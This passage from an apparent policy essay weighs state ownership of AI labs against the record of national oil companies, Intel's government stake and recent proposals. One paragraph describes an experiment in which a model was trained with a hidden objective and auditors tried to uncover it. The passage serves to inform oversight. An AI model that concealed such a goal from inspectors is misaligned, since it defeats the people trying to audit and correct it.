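The oil record documents political capture in many countries, but it contains little evidence about the risk from private oil founders, who rarely had a product that could converse with voters. AI has only a few cases of either kind, so ranking the two risks today would be mostly guesswork.

Since 2010, Google has published counts of government requests to remove content. AI labs could easily collect and publish similar counts of requests to change a model's answers, hand over users' conversations or lift a restriction, including requests from their own founders and large investors. This data would be evidence against giving the state more control if officials made most of the improper requests and labs usually gave in, and evidence for it if most came from owners.

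Outside testers could also ask each model the same political questions every month, including questions about its owner and the president. If one model's answers changed suddenly after an election, a share sale or a change of chief executive, while other companies' models stayed the same, the change would be hard to explain innocently.

A secret loyalty is harder to find. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Inspectors would therefore need that kind of access at any lab, and a classified national project might be the least willing to give it.

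If Anthropic's trust ever elects a director whom the founders oppose, or its directors block a release the founders want, that will show the trust can restrain them. Years of agreement could mean either that both sides have good judgment or that the trust never objects. For the state, the next test is Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full appeals court. A reversal would considerably strengthen a private lab's right to refuse the government, while a second loss would give every other lab a reason to drop its own conditions before the Pentagon asks.

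## Whether partial ownership avoids these problems

Most current American proposals would leave the labs partly private. Private shareholders lose money when politicians misuse a company, which gives them a reason to object. Ignoring their objections could make it harder for the government to sell them more shares. Many national oil companies, including Norway's Equinor and Brazil's Petrobras, already have private shareholders.

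### What happened when states sold shares

*Privatising national oil companies* (Wolf and Pollitt, 2008) stud 60 public share offerings by 28 national oil companies between 1977 and 2004. Most of the governments kept control. The state owned an average of 88 percent of each company before its first offering and 63 percent afterwards. The figures below describe a typical company from three years before its first offering to three years after, assuming a constant oil price of $50 a barrel.

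| Measure | Change by the year of the sale | Change over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Return on sales | Up 3.6 percentage points | Up 3.6 percentage points |
| Output | Up 17 percent | Up 40 percent |
| Capital spending | Up 8 percent | Up 47 percent |
| Employees relative to assets | Down 21 percent | Down 35 percent |

Staffing fell relative to assets mostly because the companies grew. About half employed more people after the sale than before, but their assets grew faster than their workforces.

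All of the improvement in profitability came before private investors owned any shares. A planned sale gives the finance ministry a reason to refuse political favors that would lower the sale price. If investors value an oil company at ten times its annual profit and the government is about to sell a quarter of it, a favor that costs the company $100 million a year would cut the proceeds by $250 million. Wolf and Pollitt suggest that managers first cut costs and made the easy gains in output, then made bigger investments in the years after the sale.

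Over the next five years, the median company's shares returned 26.5 percentage points more than the global oil and gas index. This makes it less likely that managers had inflated the accounts to get a better price, since the shares should then have disappointed investors.

After later share sales, neither the size of the state's remaining stake nor the loss of majority control had a clear effect on profits or output. Wolf and Pollitt conclude that a government can get much of the benefit of private capital markets while keeping a majority. The evidence for this is thin, though. Their estimate is so imprecise that going from full state ownership to none could have raised the return on sales by about 3 percentage points or lowered it by almost 5.

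Staffing was the clear exception. Companies had fewer employees relative to their assets when the state owned less, and fewer still once the state lost control. Shleifer and Vishny warned that politicians who sold shares but kept control might hire even more surplus workers, because private investors would share the cost. On average, this doesn't seem to have happened in oil.

### What else changed at the same time

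Governments that sell shares in an oil company usually make other reforms around the same time. Petrobras lost its legal monopoly in 1997 and made its main share offering in 2000, so the period that Wolf and Pollitt studied begins in the year it first faced competition. PetroChina listed in 2000, two years after China reorganized its whole oil industry. In both cases, some of the improvement may have come from the other reforms.

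Wolf and Pollitt also compared the 23 companies that first sold shares after 1988 with 21 others whose ownership hadn't changed, and this barely changed the results. The comparison rules out industry-wide trends as the explanation, but not reforms in the company's own country. They say they did not try to separate the effect of selling shares from the effects of opening the market or turning a state body into a company. They also acknowledge that governments may have chosen to sell shares in companies that were about to grow and needed money to do so.

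The sample leaves out some of the hardest cases. None of the main exporters in the Middle East sold shares in this period, and seven companies that did sell are missing because Wolf and Pollitt couldn't get their data. Companies that hide their accounts may well have improved less than those in the sample.

### How outside shareholders restrain a government

Stock exchanges require listed companies to publish audited accounts, which makes favors harder to hide. The share price shows within hours what investors think a political decision will cost. Minority shareholders can also sue, at least in countries where courts will rule against the state.

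Petrobras has faced all three, but its listing did not prevent the bribery scheme that police uncovered in 2014. Its auditor, PwC, became an obstacle only afterwards, when it refused that November to approve the quarterly accounts. Without audited accounts, Petrobras risked having to repay its bonds early. The chief executive resigned in February 2015, and in April the company wrote off the money lost to bribes. Three years later it settled with American investors for $2.95 billion, but people who had bought their shares in São Paulo got nothing from the settlement.

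The share price had a similarly limited effect. In February 2021 President Jair Bolsonaro announced that he would replace Petrobras's chief executive in a dispute over fuel prices, and the shares fell by about a fifth on the next trading day. Bolsonaro replaced him anyway, but the new chief, a retired general, also kept raising fuel prices as the oil price rose, and lost the job about a year later. Market pressure didn't save either chief executive's job, though it may have helped preserve the pricing policy.

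Private shareholders can also make a bad policy cheaper for the state. From 2011 to 2014, Petrobras sold imported fuel at a loss to hold down inflation. The government had most of the votes, but private investors owned about half of the company and so bore about half of the cost.

Saudi Aramco's outside shareholders have much less influence. The kingdom sold 1.5 percent of the company for $25.6 billion in an initial public offering in December 2019. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had talked of selling 5 percent, possibly in New York or London, but advisers worried about lawsuits and disclosure rules there, and Aramco listed only in Riyadh. Even after another sale in 2024, the state and its wealth fund own more than 97 percent. If the crown prince had Aramco give away $10 billion, private investors would bear less than $300 million of the loss, and they would have to bring any claim in a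 Saudi court.

Aramco now publishes regular accounts, but it had revealed its profits before it sold shares, when it sold bonds in April 2019. A government can therefore get more transparency without selling shares. Outside shareholders had no say when the energy ministry told Aramco in January 2024 to abandon a plan to expand its production capacity.

Anthropic's listing in November gave it the same three restraints, and they would remain if a government bought some of its shares. Bernie Sanders's bill would remove one of them, because it protects directors from lawsuits when they put the fund's goals ahead of profit. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that this protection would also cover the other board members if they went along with the government's directors.

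### Britain's hands-off stake in BP

Britain owned a large part of Anglo-Persian, later BP, for most of the twentieth century and mostly left its operations alone. The government's two directors never used their veto.

The arrangement survived a hard test in 1973, when Arab exporters cut supplies. Prime Minister Edward Heath wanted BP, of which the state then owned just under half, to keep Britain fully supplied at other countries' expense. BP's chairman, Eric Drake, replied that the company had obligations to its other customers and would need a written order naming the countries to cut off. Heath did not give one. Having private shareholders helped Drake, because he could say that he didn't work only for the government.

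A government can leave a company's operations alone and still use its other powers to help it. After Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's fields in 1951, Britain organized a boycott of Iranian oil, and in 1953 British and American intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. The United States owned none of the company and had Cold War motives, so Britain's shareholding can't be the whole explanation. But the British government was defending a company that paid it dividends as well as taxes.

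Britain cut its stake in BP from 68 to 51 percent in 1977 and sold its last shares in 1995. Its restraint as a shareholder depended on a written promise and on ministers choosing to keep that promise for decades. No American administration has made such a promise to an AI lab.

### Buying shares instead of selling them

All 28 companies in Wolf and Pollitt's study moved toward private ownership, while the AI proposals would move private labs toward the state. This difference matters most for the gains that came before the sale, which depended on the government wanting to please investors, an incentive that a government about to acquire shares would not have. Anticipation might instead harm a lab before it issues any shares to the Treasury, because investors would hesitate to fund a company that was about to halve their ownership.

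The study also can't show what happens when a state buys a small stake in a company. The companies it covers went from mostly state-owned to somewhat less state-owned, and none went from 0 to 5 percent. The state's remaining stake had no clear effect, which is mildly reassuring for small stakes, but only if the effect of state ownership is the same whether the state is buying or selling.

Argentina is a rare case of a state buying back into an oil company it had sold. It sold most of YPF in 1993 and the rest later, and the Spanish company Repsol took over. In 2012, with production falling, the government expropriated 51 percent and left the other shares trading in New York and Buenos Aires. It paid Repsol about $5 billion in bonds two years later. YPF brought in Chevron as a partner in 2013 and became the country's leading producer of shale oil.

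YPF shows that a state can take control of a listed company without ruining it, though rich shale deposits helped. It also shows how slow lawsuits can be as a remedy. YPF's bylaws required anyone who took control to offer to buy the other shareholders' shares, and Argentina didn't. Two investors sued in New York, the first in 2015. A judge awarded them $16.1 billion in 2023, and Argentina appealed. In the eight years between the first suit and that judgment, a frontier lab would have replaced its models many times.

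### Votes, board seats and vetoes

The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much power comes with it. The American government's best-known recent stake is in the chipmaker Intel. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion, all from existing federal programs, for up to 433 million shares. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* describes the stake as officially passive, with no seat on the board.

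The Commerce Department, which holds the shares, must vote them as Intel's board recommends, with a few exceptions. For example, it can vote freely on any proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government, which could include many proposals. Intel warned investors that the arrangement reduces their influence, because a large block of votes now goes automatically to the board's candidates. A similar stake in a lab would strengthen its founders or managers against other shareholders.

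The agreement also gives the government something close to a veto over selling control of Intel's foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. If Intel's ownership of the foundry falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. Wilkins and Tucker wrote in July 2026 that the government's stake was worth five times what it had paid, which implies a share price of about $100. At that price, the government would gain about $19 billion by buying the shares, at the other shareholders' expense.

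The AI proposals range from less power than this to outright control.

| Arrangement | State's share | Votes | Board seats | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 10 percent | Must mostly follow the board | None | A penalty for selling the foundry |
| U.S. Steel golden share | No claim on profits | Special rights only | One | Over plant closures and other listed decisions |
| OpenAI's idea | 5 percent | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
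| Kalash's passive fund | Small | Capped or suspended | None, or independent experts | None |
| Bernie Sanders's bill | 50 percent | Full | About half | In effect, by blocking a majority |
| Abdul El-Sayed's plan | 50 percent | Full | Half plus one | Not needed |

*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an essay from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, promises the public equal representation on each board so that the government can block harmful decisions. On a board of ten, five public directors could block any proposal but would need a sixth vote to pass their own. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), from Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan, would give them that vote by having the public appoint or elect a majority of every frontier lab's board.

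El-Sayed's campaign cites Norway's board seats at Equinor as a precedent. But Norway keeps ministers and civil servants off the company's board and leaves business decisions to professional directors, so the example supports a more limited plan than El-Sayed's.

The Sanders bill could also end the founders' control of Anthropic. The text before the U.S. Senate would give the government half of every class of a company's stock, regardless of the company's bylaws. Anthropic would presumably have to issue the government a second share identical to the one that now carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. Neither the founders nor the government could then outvote everyone else.

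### Whether a small stake leads to favoritism

R Street argues that even a minority stake lets politicians control a company and gives the state a reason to protect it. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent. The larger stake was enough to defeat a board-backed resolution that would have denied double votes to long-term shareholders such as the state. France agreed that December to cap its votes on most matters, so R Street overstates the resulting control when it calls it "limitless." But the case does show that a government can enlarge a small stake when it wants to win a vote.

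R Street's other example is Deutsche Telekom, which Germany partly privatized in 1996. The company lobbied for rules that protected its copper network, and German broadband fell behind. In 2007 Germany exempted the company's new high-speed network from some competition rules, and the EU's highest court ruled against the exemption in 2009. But R Street contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, where the Swedish and Norwegian states also owned large parts of their telephone companies, Telia and Telenor. And American regulators exempted private telephone companies from sharing new fiber lines with competitors. State ownership may have made favoritism more likely in Germany, but it doesn't explain the difference in broadband between Germany and Scandinavia.

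Intel is stronger evidence for R Street. The company's foundry lost $10.4 billion over four quarters, and potential customers doubted that it could reliably make chips in large numbers. Apple has since agreed to use the foundry, and Nvidia and SpaceX have also signed deals with Intel, all under pressure from the Trump administration, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026). eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026) links the pressure on Apple to talks over a proposed 100 percent tariff on imported chips. If these reports are right, the government found customers for Intel even though it had no board seat and little freedom in how it voted its shares.

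The government's shares in Intel may not be why it pressed Apple, though. It had promised Intel billions in grants before it owned any shares, because it wanted advanced chips made in America. It may have bought the stake and pressed Apple for the same reason. The administration has also intervened in companies it doesn't own. Fortune (2025) reported that it was already using its power over Nvidia and AMD before it had the Intel stake, and both must pay the government a percentage of their AI chip sales in China.

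*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes that a separate public fund hold shares in the labs. The fund would receive part of their income but have few or no votes and no power over model outputs. The labs would get no preference in government contracts and no automatic rescue if they failed.

Such a fund would add little to the government's existing interest in the labs' profits. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent, so the Treasury can already collect $21 of every $100 in taxable profit. A 5 percent stake would add 5 percent of the other $79, or about $4. A 50 percent stake would add almost $40 and nearly triple the government's interest. If the tax doesn't make officials protect the labs, another $4 probably won't either. But a president can boast about a rising share price, as Trump has done with Intel, while presidents rarely boast about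 tax receipts.

The companies may want favoritism more than the government does. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a version in which all the leading AI companies would hand over 5 percent. The government would then have no financial reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic, but it would have one to protect both from start-ups and free open models.

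The same is true of the Sanders bill, under which the government's stake would be ten times as large. American Action Forum warns that labs could use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep new competitors out. It also doubts that directors with identical instructions could sit on rival boards without coordinating the companies, even though the bill forbids the commission from coordinating them.

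### Whether a shareholder would regulate less strictly

Suppose a new safety rule lowered Anthropic's value by 10 percent. At its first-day trading valuation of $1.75 trillion, a government with 5 percent of the shares would lose $8.75 billion, and one with 50 percent would lose $87.5 billion. An official who proposed the rule would have to explain that loss. Kalash supports small public stakes but warns that a part-owner may be less willing to investigate a lab or enforce competition law against it.

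Britain's record with BP supports the concern. From 1965 Britain banned oil sales to Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence. An official inquiry found in 1978 that subsidiaries of BP and Shell had helped supply Rhodesia with oil for years, and that some people in the British government had known. Prosecutors brought no charges. However, the state treated Shell as gently as BP despite owning none of it, so the state's large stake in BP may not explain the leniency.

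General Motors is another ambiguous case. The US Treasury owned 61 percent of the carmaker after its 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in December 2013, losing roughly $10 billion in total. In 2010 the federal safety regulator decided not to open an investigation into airbags that had failed to inflate in some GM cars. The cause turned out to be a faulty ignition switch, which GM's compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths. The regulator had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, so the 2010 decision may not have been an attempt to protect the government's investment.

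Neither case shows whether shareholding made the regulator more lenient. A government can reduce the risk by keeping the shares away from the people who write and enforce the rules. The US government didn't do this with Intel. The Commerce Department holds the shares and also controls chip exports. The same department tests advanced AI models and put export controls on Anthropic's Fable. If it held shares in the labs, the officials deciding whether to restrict a model would work for the department that profited from its sales.
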